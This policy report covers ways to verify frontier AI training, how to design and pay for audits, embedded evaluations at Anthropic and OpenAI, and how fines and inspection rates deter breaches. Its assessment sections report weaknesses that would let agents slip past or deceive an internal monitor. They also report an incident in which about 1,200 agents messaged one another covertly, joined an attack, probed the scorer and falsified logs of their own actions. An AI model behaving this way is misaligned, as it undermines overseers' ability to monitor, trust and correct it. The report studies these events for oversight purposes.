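The repeat calculation in this method runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can attest to which program it is running. This is much more convenient than a sealed room, but *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes several drawbacks. Users have to trust the manufacturer and how it manages its keys, the protection is weak against skilled physical attacks, and current versions are generally unsuited to the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

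### Showing that a data centre isn't training

Sometimes a regulator only needs to know that a data centre isn't training a frontier model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, relies on a difference between training and inference. A model's answer to a question depends on fixed weights, the question and a limited amount of computation. A data centre could therefore answer a million questions in a million separate compartments, with nothing passing between them.

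A frontier training run can't work this way, because it has to combine lessons from an enormous amount of data in one set of weights. A run on ten trillion tokens has to combine ten million times as much data as a customer might include in a million-token prompt.

The paper's protocols are meant to check for this separation without revealing confidential information or interrupting inference. Its central claim is that a data centre couldn't pass while doing a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to beat the check. Because this claim covers methods nobody has invented yet, other researchers should try hard to disprove it before a government relies on it.

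A cruder approach is to make training impractical. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data centre into groups of machines just large enough to run current models, then limiting how much data can enter or leave each group. Users' questions and the model's answers would fit within the limit, but machines training a model together normally exchange far more data.

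Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. This estimate deserves caution because an AI model produced the analysis behind it and the company is developing the product. The company also acknowledges that the system gives weaker guarantees for smaller models. Anthropic already uses traffic limits as a security measure to make a model's weights harder to steal, according to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

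### Proving a run without revealing it

Replaying a computation requires bringing the developer's secrets into a room with the other side's computers. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving mathematically that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A developer could use one to prove that it followed a declared training procedure without showing anyone the data, the weights or the design.

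*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes a system for verifying pre-training runs. Before the run, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. During the run, the machines hash selected intermediate results at every step, and a network tap hashes the messages between machines. The auditor then picks steps at random. For each one, the developer repeats the calculation on its own chips and generates a proof that the results follow from the data and weights it committed to.

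The sampling formula used for chips also applies to checking calculations. If at least 1 percent of the numbers in a calculation are wrong and the auditor checks 4,605 of them at random, the chance of missing every wrong one is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20.

The proofs can also enforce a compute threshold. Suppose the developer commits to using no more than 10^26 operations. The proof for each step adds that step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still within the limit. Once the developer exceeds the limit, it can't produce a valid proof for the next step. But it could still start another run on unmonitored chips.

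An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training. By checking only samples, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to reduce the overhead to between 2 and 10 percent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this overhead comes from making the chips do their calculations in the same order every time, which slows them down. The 2 to 10 percent estimate applies to one way of dividing a model among machines, and a common alternative would cost more until engineers write special software for it.

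They expect a prototype in about 36 months, which looks optimistic given their list of 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest problem involves backpropagation, which calculates how to change each parameter. According to the paper, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with even a million parameters. The paper also describes earlier systems that proved single training steps for larger models, but with simplified arithmetic, so what's missing is presumably a proof for the exact arithmetic that chips perform.

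Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reasonably chose the simplest kind of training as a first target. Their design leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3, which activate only some of their parameters.

The designs differ most in what each side has to trust:

| Method | What it would show | What the parties must trust | Cost | Status |
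|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and transcripts | Sampled chips did only what the transcripts describe | Chip firmware, the list of chips, a shared cluster | Pauses, storage and repeated training; no overall estimate | Design; no secure way yet to check transcripts |
| Taps and replay | Sampled outputs came from the declared model and input | Guards, cables and each side's own computers | Target of below 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally 1% | Draft design |
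| Compartmentalization | The data centre did no frontier training | The argument that no training method could pass | Intended to let inference continue | Protocols with a theoretical argument |
| Traffic limits | Training a much larger model there would be impractical | Network equipment and guards | Standard network parts, plus changes to how developers run models | Design; prototype in development |
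| Zero-knowledge proofs | Sampled steps followed the declared procedure and limits | Taps, proof software and its mathematics | Estimated at 2–10% of training | Design with 13 open problems |

### Reinforcement learning, dispersed runs and hidden chips

Reinforcement learning is difficult for nearly all of these methods because it looks much like answering customers' questions. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a sceptical review, concludes that for this reason current prototypes for distinguishing inference from training would probably be ineffective.

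The author thinks any one of three stronger measures would probably work against today's training methods. Auditors could account for more than 95 percent of a data centre's computation or memory, wipe the machines' memory every few minutes, or replay outputs so accurately that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could hide anything, compared with about 1 percent in current prototypes. The author initially knew of no prototype that met any of these conditions, but later added that the first and third were probably workable. The author is less confident about the longer term, because developers with enough time, or with capable AI to help them, might invent training methods that need even less communication.

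Developers can also spread a run across many sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers could arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring rules. Ansari adds that if the training method needs little communication, each site's computing and network use can look like ordinary work.

Random sampling can detect a training run split among several owners if inspectors sample chips from all of them. Suppose ten companies each own 2 million chips and contribute 2,000 of them to a forbidden run. An inspector who samples 300 chips at one company has a 26 percent chance of finding a chip that took part. Sampling 300 at each of the ten raises this to 95 percent. But all ten companies have to be open to inspection, which is hard to arrange if they are in different countries.

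Harack and colleagues planned for this problem by assuming that developers can train across many sites with almost no loss of efficiency. The assumption is sensible, but it makes verification a much larger job, because small data centres would need monitoring too.

The cryptography doesn't help with chips that inspectors don't know about. According to the sceptical review, intelligence agencies' estimates of hidden military equipment have had a median error of about 15 percent. Chips may be easier to count, but Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might not be able to locate them all.

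The mathematics is the most convincing part of these proposals, because hashes and random sampling are well understood and engineers have used both for decades. It is much less certain that guards would notice an extra cable, that honest faults would be rare enough to investigate, or that the list of chips would be complete. Trials in working data centres, rather than better proofs, could settle those questions.

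*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that careless monitoring could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it. If a monitoring device can also shut chips down, the paper would require several parties to approve its use.

### From computation to safety

Even a perfect record of a training run doesn't show that the model is safe, because a model trained below a compute limit can still be dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that inspectors can use its methods to confirm that a developer obeyed a technical rule, but that somebody else has to work out whether the rule reduces the danger.

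Cankaya argues that total compute, or its split between training and inference, is little help in checking the rules that matter most, such as those that allow developers to deploy only approved models and forbid certain uses of those models. Cankaya's design therefore records individual pieces of work instead of totals.

The methods are most useful for safety when they connect a test to a particular model. Suppose a law requires a developer to test its model for biological risks before release. The developer submits a hash of the weights, and testers examine that model on a trusted cluster. After release, an inspector can check whether the model on the developer's servers has the same hash. A developer that tested a safer version and released another would fail this check. Even if the hashes match, the test may be poor, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

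Verification can also support rules about how developers train. Shavit lists rules on the contents of the training data and on how much training used reinforcement learning. A law could combine several rules, for example by forbidding models trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code from scoring above a set mark on a hacking test. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs that a developer used only eligible data and kept within quotas. For pre-training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public filter flagged no more than a set share of the data as dangerous. The value of such a proof depends on the filter's accuracy, and the filter may miss dangerous text or flag harmless chemistry lessons.

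Other duties depend on human judgement. Records of a computation cannot show whether managers took a bad test result seriously or whether a safety framework was adequate.

A national regulator could adopt one part of Shavit's scheme without waiting for new hardware. He suggested that responsible companies voluntarily publish hashes of their training transcripts, and a law could require every covered developer to deposit these hashes with the regulator each week during a run. Hashing the files would cost very little, but storing the files could be expensive, since each checkpoint of a large model may take terabytes. The deposits wouldn't reveal a secret run or prove that the transcripts were true. But a developer under investigation could no longer fabricate records after the fact, because every file it showed an inspector would have to match a hash deposited months earlier.

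## Sending in auditors and inspectors

Deposited hashes are useful only if somebody later demands the files behind them and understands those files. That person could be an auditor, whom the developer usually hires, or an inspector with legal powers. What either can find depends heavily on who pays them, what they may see, when they come, what they may publish and whom they can alert.

### Who examines, and how thoroughly

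Government inspectors can compel a developer to cooperate and don't depend on its fees, but few governments employ enough people who understand frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a profession of private auditors, including companies and non-profits. A lead auditor would hire specialists in fields such as biology and computer security and take responsibility for the whole report. A supervisory body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American board has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the Enron accounting scandal.

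An "audit" could mean a few weeks of testing one model or years of access to a whole company. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system through an external connection, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
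| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal safety records, samples of logs, interviews, versions of the model without safeguards | Problems in areas they didn't sample, undisclosed runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
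| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, defined as systems no more than a year behind the best. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, such as those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time. It describes its cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

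Neither recommended level protects a regulator against a dishonest developer. At AAL-2, auditors can find carelessness and gaps between policy and practice, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Auditors could expect to find a large hidden run only at AAL-3, and only with adequate records of how the developer used its chips. If a law requires an "audit" without saying how deep it must go, the result may be the cheapest kind.

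### Who pays: an experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and reported the results to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement. Over two years they studied 473 plants, leaving 240 of them under the old system and randomly choosing 233 for a new one. The new system changed four things:

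- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of honest measurements.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of the audited plants and took the same readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the re-checks.

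Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles such as soot and dust, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they had chosen the numbers to please their clients.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't their client. The difference therefore came from the incentives, not from some firms being more honest than others.

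The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. They fell most at the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central fund, for example, might get weaker results.

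### What this means for developers who choose their auditors

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the old Gujarat system, in which companies hired their own auditors. It requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). An audit firm that hopes to be retained again next year has a reason to avoid a damaging conclusion, even if nobody asks it to.

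Brundage and colleagues would forbid payments that depend on an audit's result, but they say this isn't enough if an auditor expects favourable findings to bring more work. They call for progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require auditors' pay to come from someone other than the developer.

A law could apply the Gujarat method by charging every covered developer a fee and letting the regulator assign the auditors. The audits would cost little compared with what these developers spend on AI. A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in AI spending over three years spends about $333 million a year, and a $1 million audit would be 0.3 percent of that.

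Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI audits than for air pollution audits. Many firms can measure dust in a chimney, but very few can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, and some of those may already work for a competitor of the developer being audited. The regulator could still choose at random among the qualified auditors who have no conflict of interest, even if only three were left.

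Re-checks work better for facts than for judgements. A second team could read a sample of the same logs and rerun a sample of the auditor's tests on the same model, using its hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. But two honest, competent auditors could disagree about whether managers take safety seriously, so a mismatch there would prove little. Auditors should report facts separately from judgements so that somebody can re-check the facts.

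### Three weeks at Anthropic

Auditors' access matters as much as who pays them. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues count two such assessments before autumn 2026, both involving METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

The first was at Anthropic in March 2026. METR (2026) sent one employee, David Rein, who spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions.

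Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Some would have let an agent avoid monitoring or deceive the monitor. Anthropic fixed one in less than a day and others later. METR said none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. Rein concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but was much less likely to catch any particular attack.

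Rein also tested whether the agents could exploit such weaknesses. Given 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, the best model classified only 59 percent correctly, and guessing would get about half. A human researcher got about 90 percent on a sample of 12. This was reassuring in March, but Rein said much of his confidence depended on agents not knowing how the monitoring worked. A more capable model, or one that had seen the relevant code, might do much better.

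A test from outside could hardly have found these weaknesses, which were in Anthropic's internal systems and not in the model it sells. But one person could cover only a small area. Charnock and colleagues note that METR doesn't mention checking what happened after the monitor raised an alarm, such as how quickly somebody reviewed it. Also, an Anthropic employee initiated the exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies that choose when to invite evaluators can avoid inviting them at awkward times.

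### Six days at OpenAI

The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular vulnerability. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but some that were looking for ways to cheat found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store.

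METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, but they also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined contained small successful falsifications, so an auditor can't assume that a log is accurate just because no human has altered it.

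Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned two days of access but invited them back twice, giving them six days in total between 29 July and 16 August.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether the set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the main message board. The check was sensible, but it relied on messages and transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, and the agents had also communicated elsewhere.

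The investigators still lacked important access. They couldn't query an unreleased internal model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had cut off access to the model after the incident. The investigators also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset.

OpenAI set the dates they could study, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded three subjects that a regulator would probably want to know about first: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned remedies.

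The investigators also had far more material than they could read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work and said it couldn't rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. But an evaluator can depend on a developer for access as well as for money. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. The Gujarat auditors faced the same kind of pressure, over fees rather than access.

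### What has come of the promises

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic acted first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish its results.

The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic designs its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design details because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it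 will generally try to share them if there is a strong enough reason.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish. A middle tier of evaluators gets more information and can publish without approval. The consulting firm Accenture, also an evaluator, is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's models.

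METR's new arrangement seems closest to AAL-2, though its continuing access goes further than that level requires. It falls short of AAL-3, where auditors have full access to every model and can examine any part of the company. OpenAI has been slower, and in mid-October UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described only a promise from OpenAI.

### When examiners come

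If a company knows when an examiner will come, it can behave well on that day. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) showed this with American air pollution. Many official monitors took a reading only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. Zou used satellite measurements to compare those days with the others and found that pollution was lower on the monitoring days.

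Particle pollution was about 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. This average difference is small, but it was larger when pollution was high and a city was in more danger of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. This suggests that local governments, which would suffer if their area failed the standard, helped to time the reductions.

A developer that expects its Illinois audit every March could prepare much more thoroughly than a city can, by postponing risky experiments, turning on extra monitoring and telling staff what to say. Unannounced visits would prevent this, but Charnock and colleagues warn that they are costly to organise because evaluators need vetting, equipment and access to systems. The regulator could arrange all of that in advance and keep only the date secret.

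Surprise inspections matter most when evidence disappears. An auditor who comes in June can't see whether employees propped open the door of a secure room in February, but can still check February's logs if the developer deposited hashes of them every week.

Another solution is to keep examiners on site permanently. The main American bank regulator does this at banks with assets above $500 billion, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Bank examiners spend much of their time reviewing records and how managers make decisions. Nuclear inspectors also walk around the plant and watch operators at work, and specialists visit for more detailed inspections.

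Inspecting an AI developer is more like examining a bank than a nuclear reactor, because the most important evidence is in its records and decisions. But an AI developer's systems change faster than a bank's, and a finding about agent monitoring could be out of date within weeks, so Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment. Resident evaluators can also check whether a promised fix works, and they don't need a new contract or new passwords after an incident.

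Inspectors stationed at a site full-time can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a metal lining less than a centimetre thick. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. They had seen some of the warning signs without realising what they meant.

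### What they publish and whom they alert

The public can't judge a developer's safety from an announcement that an audit took place. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, covering the evidence, the limits of the evaluators' access, and any recommendations the developer hasn't followed. The developer could remove sensitive details, but not findings just because it disliked them.

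Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR different terms for publishing its findings. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a description of its scope and terms, and it limited how many passages of the agents' reasoning METR could quote. METR could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important. At Anthropic, METR can publish without permission. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic's terms are better because they give readers more reason to believe that an unfavourable finding would be published.

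Even a quarterly report is too slow for an emergency. If an evaluator discovers that agents can copy a model's weights out of the company, publishing the weakness could help a thief, while telling only the manager responsible might achieve nothing. METR's public account of the March assessment describes no formal procedure for such a case. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first tell a named senior employee, then the board if the problem remains serious, and a government body in exceptional cases.

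American financial auditors already have a procedure like this. An auditor who finds a probable illegal act at a listed company must make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and management doesn't deal with it, the auditor reports formally to the board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the board doesn't, the auditor must inform the SEC. An AI law could adopt the same steps with a short deadline, and doing so would also protect auditors from being accused of breaking a confidentiality agreement.

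Developers worry that such reports could be used against them in court. Charnock and colleagues mention that a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, only the companies that allow them face this risk, so making assessments compulsory would at least remove the advantage of refusing.

### What the law lets an examiner demand

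A voluntary evaluator can only record that a developer refused access. Four legal measures would change this to different degrees.

| Measure | Who examines | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A third party that the developer retains | An annual audit of compliance with the framework duties, from 2028 | The developer chooses the auditor |
| California AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025 | Private auditors who enrol with the state | A public register, rules of conduct and a way to report misconduct by auditors | It wouldn't itself require any developer to have an audit |
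| California SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025 | Private bodies that the state approves | Voluntary certification; as introduced, a certificate would give developers a defence in some injury lawsuits | Developers could look for the most lenient body |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission, or independent experts it appoints | Access to a model, including source code, with fines for refusal | It gives no explicit right to enter a developer's offices |

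Of the American measures, only Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. These are compliance reviews, which *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* defines as independent assessments of whether a company follows its own framework. An auditor could therefore approve a developer that follows a weak framework. AB 1405 addresses the quality of auditors and would complement SB 315, because a requirement to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be one.

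SB 813's original approach is riskier. A defence against lawsuits would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also make a false certificate more valuable. If certifiers behaved like the Gujarat auditors under the old system, a developer could buy legal protection for an unsafe model, and anyone the model injured would have a weaker claim.

Article 92 gives the Commission the strongest power to test a model. The Commission can use it when a developer's answers to information requests aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. A developer that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that gives misleading information. The article covers access to models, but the weaknesses METR found at Anthropic were in the systems around the model. In competition cases, the Commission can enter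 a company's premises, examine its records and question staff. An AI inspector would often need those powers too.

### Trade secrets, scarce experts and friendly inspectors

Developers' concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator who sees a new training method can't forget it. But embedded access can be safer than sending files to an evaluator's office. Charnock and colleagues compare it with patent cases, in which lawyers read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies. The developer can also log what evaluators open and bar them from joining a competitor for a year. Under these terms, an evaluator may pose less risk than an engineer who is free to leave for a rival.

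The shortage of experts is a harder objection to answer. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave many areas unexamined. The $400,000 of credits at OpenAI suggests that AI can help with the reading, but METR's experience shows why evaluators can't yet rely on it.

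Governments, evaluators and developers all recruit from the same small group. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Scott Singer's group, lists three contributors who have since moved to new jobs, one each at Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. A strict ban on past connections would exclude many of the people who understand the subject. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees carry out specific technical tasks but not lead the audit.

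The same small community makes it likely that examiners will grow close to the companies they examine. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Anthropic announced its terms a month after the essay appeared. They answer part of the criticism by letting METR publish without approval, but they don't give METR legal authority or remove the social ties.

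Inspectors with legal authority can also become too close to the firms they inspect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Employees told him that examiners deferred too readily to the banks, and one said he had seen this begin within his first three weeks on the job.

Regulators can rotate examiners, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, but each new examiner has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the embedded team's findings should be periodically reviewed by coworkers who don't work inside the developer. This keeps the experienced examiners in place, but reviewers from the same organisation may also be reluctant to lose access. The Gujarat method avoids that problem by having people from outside the audit firm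 repeat a random sample of its measurements.

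## Setting penalties and inspection rates

Finding a violation changes little if the fine is no more than the developer saved by breaking the rule. A developer deciding whether to comply considers both the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it, so a regulator has to set penalties and inspection rates together.

### When a breach stops being worthwhile

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay by the economist Gary Becker that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break a rule when they expect more from breaking it than from their other options. For a company that weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, this gives a simple condition. The company complies if:

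p × F ≥ G

Here p is the detection probability, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains from the breach. The left side is the expected penalty.

A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion would gain $50 million by skipping a round of safety tests. If the fine is $1 million, the developer gains $49 million even if it is certain to be caught. If the fine is 3 percent of turnover, or $1.2 billion, the developer does better by complying once the probability of detection exceeds 50/1,200, or about 4.2 percent.

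That result depends on the regulator imposing the full fine. If the developer expects to pay only a tenth of it, $120 million, the detection probability has to reach about 42 percent.

The regulator can then work out how often to inspect. Suppose one inspection has a 20 percent chance of uncovering the skipped tests. With a $1.2 billion fine, the regulator needs to inspect only about one developer in five each year, chosen at random. With a $120 million fine, even inspecting every developer once a year is not enough, because the chance of detection is only 20 percent. Three independent inspections a year would raise that chance to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

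Inspections cost money and fines cost very little to collect, so the formula seems to favour rare inspections and enormous fines. Becker shows that this would be the cheapest policy if offenders were indifferent to risk. But he also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

Some companies may also like risk. Becker finds that raising the probability of detection deters such offenders more than raising the penalty by the same percentage. A developer that expects the winner of a race to take most of the market has reason to take risks, so it may respond more to frequent inspections than to a large fine. Frequent inspections also find dangerous practices sooner, which matters more for a frontier model than for most products.

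### What the laws allow

The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, both for misleading the Commission and for breaching the AI Act's other duties. California can fine up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026).

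Both states started with larger maximum penalties. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) shows that New York's act originally allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

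The table applies each maximum to the developer in the example, and assumes that its training run used $500 million of computing power.

| Law or proposal | Maximum for one violation | Detection probability needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 4.2% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | Even 100% is too low |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Even 100% is too low |
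| New York, original text | $10 million, then $30 million | Even 100% is too low |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | $50 million, then $150 million | 100%, then 33% |

The state penalties could still deter a developer from skipping an inexpensive duty, such as publishing a report on time. They could also add up if a court counted many violations. American law allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 for each car with a defeat device, so Volkswagen faced a theoretical maximum of about $18 billion for nearly 500,000 cars in the United States. But a developer has only a few frontier models. To reach $50 million under SB 53, California's attorney general would have to prove 50 separate violations, and a court might treat months of ignoring one promise as a single violation.

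The state penalties also apply only to large developers. Morrison Foerster lists four kinds of breach: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* gives the same list for New York.

The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. The maximum reaches €50 million only at a turnover of about €1.67 billion, so the EU can't use fines alone to deter a smaller developer from a breach that would earn it €50 million.

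A law could avoid both problems by basing the fine on the developer's gain from the breach. If the regulator estimates that a breach saved the developer $50 million and that it catches one such breach in ten, the fine would be $50 million divided by 0.1, or $500 million. But nobody can count the breaches that went undetected, so the true detection probability is unknown, and a smaller developer might not have $500 million.

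### Why companies comply when the fine is too small

Companies often obey rules even when they could expect to save money by breaking them. *Regulatory Dealing*, a paper on American environmental law, describes this puzzle. Firms comply much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it sees and those it does pursue can expect to pay little compared with the cost of complying.

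Some companies comply because they are honest or want a good reputation. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, mention that a firm may also comply to encourage stricter rules for the whole industry and so raise its rivals' costs.

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington suggested another explanation. The regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record and inspects the group with the worse record more often. A firm may then comply to get out of that group, even if the fine alone would not persuade it. Cason and Gangadharan tested the idea in a laboratory with these numbers, in experimental dollars:

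| | Good standing | Poor standing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each round | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught | $50 | $300 |
| Expected fine for a breach | $10 | $150 |
| How a firm changes group | Inspectors catch it in a breach | Inspectors find it complying, which gives it a 90% chance of returning |

Complying costs $200 a round. A firm in poor standing that thinks only about the current round will break the rule, because it expects to pay only $150 in fines for doing so. But if it complies, it has a 45 percent chance of regaining good standing, where a breach costs only $10 on average.

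Suppose each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. A firm in poor standing that keeps breaking the rule expects to pay $1,500 in total. If it instead complies until it regains good standing, then cheats until inspectors catch it again, it expects to pay about $877. If compliant firms had only a 10 percent chance of returning to good standing, the second strategy would cost about $1,737, and firms in poor standing would have no reason to reform.

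Under the $877 strategy, a firm complies in about 31 percent of rounds, and inspectors visit in about 29 percent. If inspectors visited every firm at that rate and always imposed the $300 fine, the expected fine would be only $88, and a firm that weighed only money would never comply.

The 114 students in the experiment followed the theory only roughly. Under the theory, with these numbers, they would always have complied in poor standing and never in good standing. They complied 63 percent of the time in poor standing and 11 percent in good standing.

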